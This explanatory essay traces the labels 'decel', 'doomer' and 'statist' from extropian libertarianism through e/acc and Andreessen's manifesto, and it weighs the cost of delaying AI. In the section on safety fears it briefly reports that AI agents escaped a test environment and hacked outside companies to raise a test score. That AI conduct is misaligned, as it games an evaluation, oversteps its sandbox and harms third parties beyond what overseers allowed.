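# The charge that AI safety advocates became statists and decelerationists

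## Technological optimism before the split over AI

AI safety advocates believe that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe, and they want research, rules or delay to prevent it, though they disagree a good deal about which of these would work. Several of the first people to take the danger seriously came from a libertarian and strongly pro-technology culture that grew up in California and on internet mailing lists in the late 1980s and the 1990s. After 2023, when some safety advocates called for pauses, laws and treaties, some venture capitalists, technologists and libertarian policy analysts accused them of turning against progress and freedom, calling them "decels" (short for decelerationists) and "statists".

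Whether anyone turned against anything depends on where they began.

### The extropians

The most distinctive group in the early culture called themselves extropians. Their founder, Max More, grew up in Bristol as Max O'Connor and moved to Los Angeles in 1987 to study for a doctorate in philosophy. *How 1990s Libertarians Laid the Groundwork for Cryptocurrency*, a history from the libertarian magazine Reason, dates the start of the movement to the autumn of 1988, when More and a fellow student, Tom W. Bell, printed 50 copies of a journal called *Extropy*. Bell, who wrote as Tom Morrow, had coined the word as the opposite of entropy, the tendency of things to run down. The two men later set up an Extropy Institute, which the Reason history dates to 1990 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005) dates to 1992. Bostrom suggests that the institute's email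 list mattered more than its conferences because it brought together people who had been working on odd futuristic ideas in isolation.

Extropians were transhumanists, who wanted people to use technology to go beyond the natural limits of the human body and mind. They looked forward to very long or endless lives, artificial intelligence, settlements in space and the copying of human minds into computers. Many science fiction readers hoped for the same, but the extropians had a distinct view of how such a future would come about, which More took largely from the economist Friedrich Hayek. Hayek held that the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among millions of people, so no planner can gather it, while free exchange puts it to use and produces a "spontaneous order" that nobody designed. More applied this to invention, arguing that progress would follow without a plan if people were free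 to experiment and trade. He rejected the *Star Trek* picture of a humanity that settles down under one wise world government.

On this view, government could only get in the way, because taxes took resources from people who would have built things with them and regulations stopped people from trying things out. The programmer Hal Finney, writing in *Extropy* in 1993, urged fellow extropians to work on untraceable digital cash because he feared a future of greater government power and intrusion. In *The Tomorrow People*, published in the British newspaper *The Observer*, McClellan (1995) described the extropians as libertarians who wanted to privatise the oceans and the air.

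The written extropian creed was milder than that, and it changed over time. More's *The Extropian Principles* (1998) listed "open society" in place of the earlier "spontaneous order", which Bostrom reads as More distancing himself from the libertarian element. More was still "skeptical of coercive political solutions" and rejected central control by experts. But he described law and government as means to happiness and progress, to be judged by their results, and he favoured "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies", while promising in the same sentence not to stifle advance. A former extropian who later asked for care with AI could therefore cite the founder's own text, though most of it would count against a call for compulsion.

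### From optimism to existential risk

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who became perhaps the best-known person warning about AI, was an active member of the extropian list in the late 1990s and early 2000s. In his essay *Raised in Technophilia* (2008), he recalled his father saying that if the present system had existed a century earlier, it would have outlawed cars to protect the saddle industry. At nine he read the science fiction writer Jerry Pournelle's *A Step Farther Out*, a reply to forecasts of famine and exhausted resources. He came away seeing the scientists and engineers who had raised living standards on one side, and the people who had opposed vaccination, anaesthetics and steam engines on the other. He especially disliked those in the middle, who said that technology was good when properly regulated and set up committees to look cautious.

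This optimism first weakened in 1997 or 1998, during an argument about molecular nanotechnology, the proposed building of machines atom by atom. Other enthusiasts were saying that defence against hostile nanotechnology would be easy, perhaps with walls of diamond. Yudkowsky answered that diamond does not withstand a nuclear weapon and that attack had beaten defence since 1945. He noticed then, for the first time, that the survival of intelligent life from Earth might be at stake. He decided that people had to speed up and develop AI before nanotechnology arrived, which he had wanted to do anyway. His change of mind about AI itself came later, as did the venture capitalist Peter Thiel's money for his research institute. The essay is a recollection from ten years on, so its details may not be reliable, but it describes a change in Yudkowsky's estimate of what a technology could do, and the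 state has almost no part in it.

Bostrom came from the same milieu but went in a different direction. In 1998 he and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, which they intended to serve transhumanists across the political spectrum and to be more academically respectable than earlier transhumanism. By 2001, according to *The Misfit Prodigy*, a biographical chapter on Bostrom, he was studying existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. He wrote that nanotechnology and machine intelligence might interfere with the species' ascent to a transhuman future. This worry makes most sense to someone who expects that future to be very good, because they see more to lose than someone who thinks technology has little left to offer.

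Extropians as a group did not become AI safety advocates. Both the safety advocates and the accelerationists who oppose them can trace their origins to the extropian mailing list. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (January 2026) reported an online debate about AI between More, Yudkowsky, the researcher Anders Sandberg and the artist Natasha Vita-More, all of them influential on the old list. Unlike Yudkowsky, Giulio Prisco, an extropian since the 1990s, welcomed effective accelerationism (e/acc), an online movement that wants AI developed as fast as possible and without regulation. He wrote in Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (2023) that e/acc gave him much the same feeling that extropy once had.

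### What safety advocates fear

Developers train a modern AI system by rewarding results they like, and the goal it ends up pursuing may differ from the one they intended. Researchers call such a system misaligned. A weak misaligned system is a nuisance, but a very capable one could do enormous harm without malice, because it might seek money, computing power and freedom from interference, which are useful for almost any goal. In Bostrom's example, a machine is told to raise a paperclip factory's output. If it can keep improving itself and has no other goal, it turns the Earth into paperclip factories. OpenAI disclosed a small real case in July 2026. Its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test, as Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). According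 to Fortune (2026), researchers at the leading laboratories worry most about misalignment combined with AI that designs its own successors, since a flaw might pass into the next generation before people found it.

### Precaution and permission

Under the precautionary principle, a new activity should wait until someone has shown it to be safe enough. Regulators approve medicines this way. Thalidomide, a drug that deformed unborn children, went on sale in 50 countries, but American regulators had not approved it. According to figures Yudkowsky repeats in his 2008 essay, about 10,000 children worldwide were born with malformations, 17 of them in the United States.

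Delay also has victims, who are harder to see. Yudkowsky cited an estimate that the longer American approval process prevents some 5,000 casualties a year and causes at least 20,000 to 120,000 by delaying good drugs. A reader objected beneath the essay that this leaves out quack remedies whose sellers never apply because they know they would fail. The objection seems fair and makes the ratio much less certain. But delaying good drugs still causes harm that techno-libertarians (people who favour fast technological progress, driven by free markets with little state control) think regulators habitually ignore.

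Their own rule is permissionless innovation, under which the law allows a new technology by default and society deals with harms as they appear. For example, manufacturers sold cars for decades before governments required seat belts, and nobody first had to prove that driving was safe. But another of Yudkowsky's readers pointed to the "red flag" laws, which allowed some early motor vehicles on the road only if a person walked ahead to give warning. Max More later proposed a "proactionary principle" in the spirit of permissionless innovation. Under this principle, policymakers should account for the harm done by restrictions and lost opportunities, and prefer measures in proportion to the probability and size of the harm they address.

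Some transhumanists thought Bostrom was on the wrong side of this divide. An essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies calls his idea of existential risk "rather un-transhumanist in spirit" and his outlook "precautionary rather than proactionary", because he dwells on preventing the worst and neglects what a superintelligence might make possible. This is a reasonable description of his emphasis but a weaker objection, since More's principle itself requires measures in proportion to the harm, and no harm is larger than extinction.

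Permissionless innovation depends on surviving one's mistakes. A bad car kills some people, and the next model is better. Yudkowsky recalls that as a boy he read, but failed to take in, Pournelle's warning that in space, if you are careless in sealing your pressure suit just once, you die. Someone may want cars, drugs and rockets free of prior approval and still make an exception for a technology whose first serious failure could be the last. The techno-libertarian can reply that nearly everyone who wanted to restrict an invention thought it was the exception. Yudkowsky grants much of this, since he thinks people have historically been too cautious. The principles alone therefore settle little, and much depends on how likely one thinks the catastrophe is.

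### Two charges that come apart

A decelerationist wants to slow technology, and a statist trusts state power to do it or, more broadly, looks to the state for solutions. Critics often make both charges together, and some proposals do give grounds for both. For example, the open letter of March 2023, signed by Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio according to Gizmodo, asked laboratories for a six-month pause and asked governments to impose one if the laboratories did not act quickly.

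A person can easily be a statist without being a decelerationist, or the reverse. In *Citizen Cyborg* (2004), the sociologist James Hughes defended what he called democratic transhumanism. He welcomed the same technologies as the extropians and wanted people to have them, but he wanted government to do much more to make them safe and spread their benefits beyond a rich or tech-savvy few. An extropian would have called him a statist on economics, but nobody could sensibly have called him a decelerationist.

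The opposite case is a slowdown by agreement between companies. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (3 September 2026), three lawmakers from California, New York and Illinois responded to reports of misbehaving AI agents. The California State Senate's *Bores, Didech and Wiener propose independently verified agreement* describes their request that the leading companies agree among themselves to pace the development of more powerful models until safety research catches up, and let independent parties verify that they comply. All three lawmakers had also written AI safety laws, so they are poor examples of people who distrust the state, but a libertarian could support the agreement while opposing all of those laws.

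Other positions are not well described as either statist or decelerationist. In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which eventually had 1,386 signers. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for a deliberate slowdown. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, as The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* notes. The signers appealed to the state, but for an option they might never want to use.

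"Decel" also leaves open what the person wants slowed. In 2008, years after he had begun to worry about AI, Yudkowsky still thought regulators approved drugs too slowly. The word does not describe him at that date if it means hostility to technology in general. A narrower meaning, wanting one particular technology to advance more slowly, would fit many people who favour nearly all the others.

### The proposals that drew fire

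Most of the dispute is about five proposals. In these debates, a frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. The last entry draws on White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* and Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026).

- March 2023: an open letter calls for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems.
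- 2024: California's legislature passes SB 1047, a bill on the safety of frontier models, and the governor vetoes it.
- 2025: California enacts SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.
- 2025: New York adopts the RAISE Act, its own law on the safety of frontier models.
- September 2026: Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, calls on companies to pace the frontier, and the four biggest laboratories endorse a slower pace on 12 September.

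## How "doomer" and "decel" became labels for AI safety advocates

The roots of "doomer" and "decel" predate the dispute over these proposals, and neither word originally meant someone who worries about AI.

"Doomer" comes from online forums about peak oil, the point at which world oil production would reach its maximum and start to fall. By 2008, some members who expected industrial society to collapse soon after that point were calling themselves doomers. Not all of them meant that they had despaired. Paul Chefurka, a Canadian who accepted the name, ran a website that advised people to eat lower on the food chain, alter their homes for hard times and consider not having children. Chris Lisle, a US Army Ranger who wrote survival advice, told his fellow doomers to "adopt a positive attitude".

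The word later became gloomier. In September 2018, users of the message board 4chan began posting a cartoon of the "Doomer", a man in his twenties with a dark beanie and a cigarette who had stopped trying. The following year, the novelist Jonathan Franzen argued in The New Yorker that it was too late to avert climate catastrophe, and the arguments over his essay introduced the word to the general public. So before "doomer" was applied to AI safety advocates, it already suggested someone who had given up, and it had been used for people who predicted a collapse that had not happened.

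"Decelerationist" has a different history. The dictionary entry *decelerationist* quotes a 2014 book by Jason M. Adams, who used the word for followers of the economist E. F. Schumacher and the writer Kirkpatrick Sale. These followers wanted to slow technology and the economy as a whole, and put their hopes in local democracy. Effective accelerationists on Twitter spread the short form, "decel".

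### How effective accelerationism began

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) started with a newsletter at the end of May 2022. Most accounts credit four pseudonymous authors, known on Twitter as zestular, Beff Jezos, bayeslord and creatine_cycle. Know Your Meme's *e/acc (Effective Accelerationism)* attributes the newsletter itself to zestular and quotes the group taking credit for "inventing a new philosophy with the boys". Nadia Asparouhova reports in The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* that Jezos later admitted his own announcement was a bit of a "shitpost".

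The founders described the movement's origins on 3 March 2023, in a live audio discussion on Twitter Spaces with the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and Amjad Masad, head of the software company Replit. According to the transcript, *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca*, it began with five or ten people, sometimes twenty, talking online at three or four in the morning. "We started ripping on EAs and AI safety," Jezos recalled, along with everyone else he regarded as a hall monitor, and "we bonded over that". EAs are effective altruists, whose movement tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good and funds much of the work on AI safety. By this account, the group was already mocking AI safety before its own movement had a name. Because effective altruism was popular, the group decided to "troll them a bit", and zestular supplied a name that parodied theirs.

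The founders of e/acc also had a more serious motive, which was fear of state control. In early 2022 bayeslord had been discussing a 2019 paper by Nick Bostrom, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, and took it to recommend a world government with total surveillance. (Bayeslord admitted this was "super paraphrasing".) Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire who gave heavily to effective altruist causes, was gaining political influence at the time, and bayeslord began to think such a government might really come about. This fear was part of e/acc from early on and shaped what the founders meant by "decel". Jezos told the March audience that slowing things down and seeking control were "the same goal", so the word accused safety advocates of both.

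The movement's beliefs, which mixed thermodynamics with free-market economics, were vague in places. bayeslord thought this had helped the movement, because its founders were too busy to write 50,000-word rebuttals and so gave critics little to attack. Andreessen and Garry Tan, president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, put "e/acc" in their Twitter profiles. In December 2023 Forbes revealed that Beff Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. A media forensics centre at the University of Colorado Denver compared recordings of the two voices and confirmed that they matched. Forbes defended its decision to name him as in the public interest, and Verdon posted a photograph under his own name the next day.

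### The first uses about AI

It is hard to say who first called an AI safety advocate a doomer or a decel. Jezos and bayeslord used neither word in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, published in July 2022. They called their opponents "proponents of deceleration and AGI alarmists". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that can do more or less any mental work a person can. In the Twitter discussion eight months later, the speakers used both words freely. Jezos described clever friends as "doomerpilled" from reading too much Yudkowsky and LessWrong, the forum that grew out of Yudkowsky's writing. Masad spoke of "AGI doomerism" and complained that "the problem is the decels".

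These may be the earliest firmly dated uses of the words about AI, but the words were surely not new that evening. Jezos introduced "decel psyop" with the words "we call it", and when a participant asked what the decels were currently proposing, nobody asked who they were. "Decel" in this sense probably arose between the summer of 2022 and the following spring. "Doomer" could easily be older, since it was already common slang and anyone might have applied it to AI. Much of the evidence would be in old tweets and unrecorded conversations, so we may never know when either word was first used this way.

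The sound of "decel" probably helped it catch on. The ending recalls "incel", the name for men who resent their lack of sexual partners, so the word sounds insulting even to people who don't know what it abbreviates. Jezos also used "doomercel", and Studio Dirt's guide to the labels circulating in late 2023 listed "safetycels".

At first "decel" covered far more people than AI safety advocates. Masad used it for rich, socially isolated people who keep basic technology from poor countries. Asparouhova thought the typical decel in the technology industry would be a comfortable employee of a very large company who chases promotions and builds nothing new.

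### Into the press and the government

The open letter asking for a six-month pause appeared later in March 2023, and "doomer" soon appeared in the trade press. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* treated the letter as more fearmongering and claimed to envy AI doomers because having no evidence was "extremely convenient" for them.

The general public first encountered e/acc vocabulary during the OpenAI crisis of November 2023, when the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within days. The board said Altman had not been candid with it, but many onlookers saw a fight between effective altruists and accelerationists. In Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, the technology critic Molly White wrote that this was when "effective accelerationism" began to enter the mainstream. She thought both philosophies were thin cover for the industry's usual impulses. In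 the first response from high office, Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, warned against e/acc's attitude that December and said that "you can't break things when you are talking about AI".

Officials in the second Trump administration adopted the accelerationists' vocabulary. In August 2025 David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, wrote on X that the "Doomer narratives were wrong", arguing that no single model had improved itself and left its rivals far behind. The word was in wide use in September 2026, after a researcher's resignation from Anthropic had alarmed the public and Dario Amodei had called for a slower pace. Sugata AI's *AI and the end of humanity?* includes a CNN headline in which a Trump official answers the warnings with "OK, 'doomer'". *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) described the president's "war on AI doomers", and *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic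 CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported an effort to make Amodei the face of "doomerism".

Trump himself used the word "hoax", which is a different accusation because a hoaxer knows that disaster isn't coming, while a doomer sincerely believes that it is. It is therefore inconsistent to call the same person both.

"Decel" is no longer used only for AI safety advocates. 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* used it to criticize Trump.

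### What the labels assert

"Doomer" conflates how likely someone thinks a catastrophe is with how that person feels about it. AISafety.info's *What is an "AI doomer"?* separates three views that can earn a person the name. The mildest, held by many researchers and heads of AI companies, is that extinction caused by AI is plausible enough to justify some sacrifice to prevent it. The second, held by Yudkowsky, is that extinction is very likely but still worth fighting. The third is that extinction is certain and there is no point in trying to prevent it. The word has this third meaning in climate debates and in the 4chan cartoon, but hardly anyone holds that view about AI, and people who sign letters, draft laws and start research institutes are still trying to prevent extinction.

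Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, has proposed labels based only on the probability a person gives to an AI catastrophe. People who put it under 2% are "AGI risk fractionalists", those at about 2–20% are "AGI-wary", those at 20–80% "AGI-alarmed" and those above 80% "AGI-grim". The names have not caught on, but the scale is useful. When Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, was asked for her "p(doom)", her own estimate of that probability, she said she was an optimist. Asked whether that meant zero, she said it was more like 15%. Khan is therefore AGI-wary on Bensinger's scale and also an optimist, a combination that the label "doomer" does not cover.

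The label "decel" implies that people who want to slow one technology want to slow them all. Studio Dirt defined it as "de-accelerationists/de-growthers", and Jezos declared that "degrowth is death". The degrowth movement wants rich societies to produce and consume less, mainly for the sake of the environment. The pause proposed in the 2023 letter, by contrast, covered only AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. Someone could sign the letter and still want more houses, more nuclear power and quicker approval of medicines. AISafety.info observes that many so-called doomers are optimistic about progress but make an exception for AI.

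Some of them have also funded AI companies. Jaan Tallinn, one of the best-known people in the supposed doomer camp, was an early investor in DeepMind. According to Salon (2024), he also put $25 million into Anthropic and led the $124 million funding round that got the company started. These investments may have been unwise or inconsistent, but they would be strange for a decelerationist to make.

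People who ask for a pause can't object to "decel" in its narrow sense. By September 2026, though, that sense also covered Amodei and the heads of the other large laboratories. It would be silly to call them enemies of technology, since they were still building and selling the most capable models in the world.

### The failed-prophecy argument

Calling someone a "doomer" also hints at the argument that people have always predicted the end of the world and have always been wrong. Marc Hyden made a version of this argument in *Is AI doomsday another bust?*, a newspaper column of 21 September 2026 from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. He starts with the Mayan calendar, which supposedly set the end of time for 21 December 2012, and the climate activist Greta Thunberg, who "seemed to forecast an apocalypse by 2023", and he calls AI "the latest fear".

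Hyden was responding to Jacob Coxon, the researcher who had left Anthropic. Coxon had warned that by the end of 2027 "things could be out of control already", and a colleague had put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that such numbers were routine among AI researchers, but that millions of people were hearing them for the first time. Hyden's reference to the Mayan calendar suggests that he doubts the fear, but he does not conclude that it is false. He says that nobody can tell the future, leaves readers to choose between Trump and the industry, and recommends that companies regulate themselves.

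Past false alarms show that people are prone to expect the end of the world and to sound very sure about it, so their confidence is weak evidence that they are right. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula for estimating the chance of something that has never happened, gives a rough estimate of 1/(n + 2) after n trials without it. After 99 false alarms, the chance that the next one is true would be 1 in 101, or about 1%.

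A 1% risk is well below the 10% that alarmed the public, but 1% of eight billion people is still 80 million expected deaths, too many to ignore. The calculation also proves too much, because it gives the same 1% to the next person who predicts the apocalypse from a calendar, and nobody should spend money on that prediction. Counting alarms doesn't distinguish such a prediction from a warning that comes with a causal explanation. To do that, one has to judge whether the explanation is any good.

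Past predictions of human extinction are also a poor test because only survivors can review them. Any generation that does so will find that every prediction failed, whether its ancestors were perfectly safe or very lucky. AISafety.info's *What is "p(doom)"?* concludes that no usable frequency exists. One can count extinctions of other species or causes of mass death among humans, but the answer depends on which of these one thinks AI resembles. Predictions of smaller disasters are a fairer test, and some came true. For example, a person in thirteenth-century China who expected the Mongols to conquer the country was right.

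The blogger Scott Alexander challenged an argument similar to Hyden's, that people once feared coffee and were wrong, in an essay released in audio as Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *Desperately Trying To Fathom The Coffeepocalypse Argument* (2024). In a discussion among his readers at Astral Codex Ten, a teacher complained that whenever someone says children today are in trouble, somebody quotes Plato saying the same of children in his time, as if that showed the present trouble to be imaginary. Another reader replied that the quotation works because people can't tell whether it describes ancient Greece or modern Europe. This seems a fair point, because if people would make the same complaint whatever the children were like, the complaint is poor evidence about the children.

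Masad made a similar point about AI in the 2023 discussion, saying that myths of technology out of control go back thousands of years. If people would fear thinking machines no matter what the machines did, the fear alone is weak evidence of danger. But people have also feared plague for thousands of years, and plague was real. Some of the present worry also responds to events, such as OpenAI's agents breaking out of a test environment in July 2026, whereas nothing comparable happened before the end of the Mayan calendar.

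*Red teaming existential risk from AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a more careful case for discounting the warnings, without bringing in the prophets. It draws on the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research on forecasting to argue that specialists consistently overestimate the dangers from their own field, and that forecasts more than ten years ahead are almost useless for policy. The first point is a good reason to give less weight to Coxon and the colleague, who both worked in the field. The second applies less to them, because the essay allows that forecasts over one year, and even five, may be reasonable, and Coxon's deadline was about fifteen months off.

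If 2027 ends and nothing has gone out of control, that would count against Coxon, though not decisively, because Coxon said "could". It would count even less against someone who gave a 10% chance over a decade, since that person thought there was a 90% chance that nothing would happen. Critics find this maddening, and *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) takes its title from the complaint. Critics can fairly call some claims refuted and others unfalsifiable, but the same claim can't be both. The charge of unfalsifiability is fair when a safety advocate offers neither a date nor any sign to watch for. Whatever one thinks of the conclusion, Sacks at least compared a particular forecast with what had happened. But that forecast didn't cover an AI that takes over only after several companies have reached similar abilities, so its failure doesn't rule out that scenario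 or many others.

### Who accepts the labels

People called doomers seldom use the word for themselves. Besides finding it rude, they mainly object that it turns an opinion into an identity. Someone who puts the risk at 30% might lower it to 10% after reading a good argument, but that is harder if changing their mind also means leaving a group. They also complain that the word is unclear, since some people reserve it for those who put the risk above 80% and others apply it to anyone who is worried at all.

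People who still use "doomer" say they need a short label. They argue that "AI safety" no longer works because it now covers people with quite different concerns, and Yudkowsky himself has stopped using it. "AI pessimist" would be more polite, but few people have adopted it. Almost no one seems willing to be called a "decel".

The accelerationists chose their own name and enjoy it, though they also complain of being caricatured. When critics thought e/acc opposed all work on making AI reliable, bayeslord replied that this work was valuable and that the movement only wanted "the apocalyptoids and the power hungry to lose". Andreessen was a little hesitant at first, telling the founders in March 2023 that he might not be a full effective accelerationist but was certainly an "un-ironic accelerationist", because he thought the trouble with the last fifty years had been too little change.

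## The accelerationist case and the Techno-Optimist Manifesto

Jezos and bayeslord set out the accelerationists' theory in July 2022 in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a list of points that moves from physics to a defense of free markets. Andreessen's manifesto of October 2023 also defended free markets but left out most of the physics, and it reached a much wider public.

### From thermodynamics to free markets

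In the notes, Jezos and bayeslord start from the physicist Jeremy England's work on "dissipative adaptation", the tendency of matter to rearrange itself into forms that capture and use up energy well. Life is one such form, and life that copies itself captures more. Intelligence helps living things find energy. They see companies and states as larger organisms made of many people, and capitalism, which moves resources towards the useful ones, as a kind of intelligence. A civilisation that spread to other stars would capture far more energy than ours, so they want people to speed the process up and follow the "will of the universe".

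The argument for free markets draws on Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection. According to the notes, it states that the average fitness of a population rises at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness among its members. For example, suppose half of an industry's output comes from firms growing at 2% a year and half from firms growing at 10%, so average growth is 6%. A year later the faster firms produce about 52% of the output, and average growth has risen to 6.15%. It keeps climbing towards 10%, whereas it would have stayed at 6% if a regulator had made every firm grow at that rate.

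Jezos and bayeslord think control from above suppresses this variance. They also think officials must rely on models simple enough for a person to understand, and that no such model will work for a chaotic economy, even if the officials can watch everyone all the time. They add that corruption at the top harms everything below it.

This is a respectable argument against planning an economy, but a poor reason to expect advanced AI to be safe. Fitness here means success at growing and spreading, and the theorem does not show that the fittest system would be kind to humans. The notes contain no argument that markets would keep AIs obedient. An accelerationist could argue that rival companies would own rival AIs, customers would desert any that misbehaved, and no single system could dominate the rest. That would probably work for ordinary faults, but not if the AIs did better by cooperating against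 people, or if people could not recover from the first serious failure.

The founders were not very attached to human survival. They declared "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", and some called themselves post-humanists, who expect intelligence to leave the human body behind to reach the stars. They argued that humans would never have existed if every species had feared its successors. This is true, but it is little comfort to humans if they are the ones being replaced. One reader answered with a story about a doctor who won't treat your mother's cancer on the grounds that the universe wants her nutrients back. The story illustrates that the universe may tend towards an outcome without giving anyone a reason to help bring it about.

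### What the manifesto argues

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) argues that "everything good is downstream of growth" and that growth comes only from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Because rich countries are losing population and resources are limited, he says, only technology can sustain growth forever. He adds that technology has solved problems that once looked permanent, citing the Green Revolution as the answer to hunger and vaccines as the answer to pandemics. He concludes that more technology can solve any material problem, including those technology created. A safety advocate could accept everything before that conclusion but object that people were able to solve the earlier problems only because humanity survived them.

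On markets, Andreessen takes up Hayek's argument about scattered knowledge, which had attracted the extropians thirty years earlier. He adds an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators capture only about 2% of the value they create, and the rest goes to society. If that is right, holding back an invention mostly hurts the people who would have used it. This is a good answer to anyone who dismisses the manifesto as an investor's plea for higher returns.

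But Nordhaus's figure also poses a problem for Andreessen's argument. If a company's gains are a small fraction of the benefit to society, its losses may also be a small fraction of the harm when its system hurts people who never bought it. Prices carry a lot of information about what buyers and sellers want, but very little about dangers to everyone else. Hayek's argument is still strong against letting an agency decide what each laboratory may build, because the agency would know less than the laboratories do, but it is much weaker against making the laboratories publish what they know.

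Andreessen's third step is AI, which he calls a "universal problem solver". He says it could prevent many common deaths, including those from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war. He wants intelligence and energy to reinforce each other until physical goods are as cheap as pencils and the human population can grow to 50 billion or more. He expects machines to make workers more productive and raise their wages, and he believes people will always be the masters of technology. Here he disagrees with Jezos and bayeslord, who head his list of 56 "patron saints" and who looked forward to intelligence leaving the human form. He says the machinery of technology and capital may be "the most pro-human thing there is".

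Andreessen's main example of the harm caution does is nuclear power. In 1973 President Nixon called for 1,000 nuclear plants by the year 2000, but the country did not build them. Andreessen blames the precautionary principle, which he says was invented to stop civilian nuclear power, and calls this "perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in my lifetime". He gives no source for the principle's origin, because the manifesto lists "patron saints" in place of endnotes. Nuclear power is still his best example, because people who fear a meltdown seldom think about deaths from coal smoke. But praising Nixon's plan is inconsistent with the manifesto's argument against central planning.

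### The "Enemy" section

The manifesto includes an often-quoted list of enemies, which Andreessen says are "not bad people – but rather bad ideas". He writes that a "mass demoralization campaign" has worked against technology and life for six decades under various names. He gives twelve, starting with "existential risk" and including "sustainability", "social responsibility", "trust and safety", "tech ethics", "risk management" and "de-growth". He says that many of the ideas behind the campaign derive from Communism.

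He then lists the enemies, which include stagnation, bureaucracy, thought control, the precautionary principle and "statism, authoritarianism, collectivism, central planning, socialism". He also lists "deceleration, de-growth, depopulation", which he describes as a nihilistic wish for fewer people, less energy and more suffering and death. Another enemy is the "Universal and Homogeneous State" of Alexandre Kojève, a philosopher who thought history would end in one worldwide state of equal citizens. The manifesto therefore contains both the decel charge and the statist charge, along with the fear of world government that Peter Thiel has also voiced. Andreessen does not use the word "doomer" or name any living opponent in the manifesto.

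Andreessen also lists regulatory capture, monopolies and cartels as enemies, so the manifesto is not a simple defence of big companies. In June 2023 he had argued that some businesses welcome AI regulation because it shuts out competitors. He isn't an anarchist either, since he values markets partly because they pay for basic research, welfare programmes and national defence.

The section is badly wrong about existential risk. The idea came out of transhumanism, from people who wanted more technology, more energy and vastly more people than Andreessen does. Listing it with "de-growth" makes sense only if the two have the same aim. He also does not quite keep to his distinction between ideas and people, since he says those "captured" by the ideas suffer from resentment, bitterness and rage.

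Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) described most of the manifesto as a statement of Andreessen's familiar faith in technology, but said he "jumps the shark" near the end. Andreessen calls techno-optimism a material philosophy, not a political one, but Fortune (2023) described the manifesto as above all a political and economic tract. The pro-growth writer James Pethokoukis wrote in *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism* that he had yet to find even a word he disagreed with.

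### Is slowing AI "a form of murder"?

The manifesto's most serious accusation is that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and that deaths are "a form of murder" when someone blocked the AI that could have prevented them.

"Murder" is the wrong word because it normally means killing someone on purpose, and a person who supports a pause does not intend anyone's death. If failing to bring a cure sooner were murder, an investor who funded a dating app instead of a drug company would be guilty too. But an avoidable delay to life-saving medicine is still terrible, so the claim about lives deserves an answer.

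About 62 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year, or 0.76%. If AI would have prevented a share f of those deaths, a one-year delay causes 62 million × f additional deaths. If the extra year of safety work lowers the probability of extinction by d, it saves 8.2 billion × d lives in expectation. The lives lost and saved are equal when d = 0.76% × f.

| Share of deaths AI would prevent (f) | Lives a one-year delay costs | Cut in extinction risk needed to break even |
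|---|---|---|
| 100% | 62 million | 0.76 percentage points |
| 50% | 31 million | 0.38 |
| 10% | 6.2 million | 0.076 |
| 1% | 620,000 | 0.0076 |

Here, f is the share of deaths that AI would eventually prevent, because a delay pushes back all the later benefits as well as the first year's. If AI ends up preventing half of all deaths after twenty years of trials, a one-year delay today leads to extra deaths twenty years from now, equal to half of one year's total. No AI would cure much in its first year, so using the eventual share makes f larger. This favours the accelerationists, provided that the whole delay carries through to patients.

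If someone puts the risk of extinction at 10% and thinks a year of safety work would lower it to 9%, a year's delay saves 82 million lives in expectation. That is more than AI could save in a year even if it prevented every death. If someone puts the risk at 1% and also expects the work to remove a tenth of it, the delay saves only 8.2 million lives, and it leads to more deaths on balance if AI would prevent more than about 13% of deaths. Someone who thinks the risk is practically zero, as Andreessen seems to, would expect nearly any delay to cause more deaths than it prevents. His claim that slowing AI would cost lives therefore follows from his view of the risk, and it can't be used to defend that view.

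To justify a delay, safety advocates have to show how much it would reduce the risk, not just that the risk is large. If the risk is 10% and a year of work would leave it at 10%, there is no reason to wait.

In this sum, saving someone aged ninety counts the same as saving a child. If the people AI saved gained ten years each on average, while extinction took forty from everybody, the break-even figures would fall to a quarter of those in the table. If AI cured ageing, extinction would also take away the very long lives people would otherwise have had, and the figures would return to roughly those in the table. A pause only on new frontier models would leave the existing ones in use in hospitals and laboratories, so f should include only the lives that further improvement would have saved.

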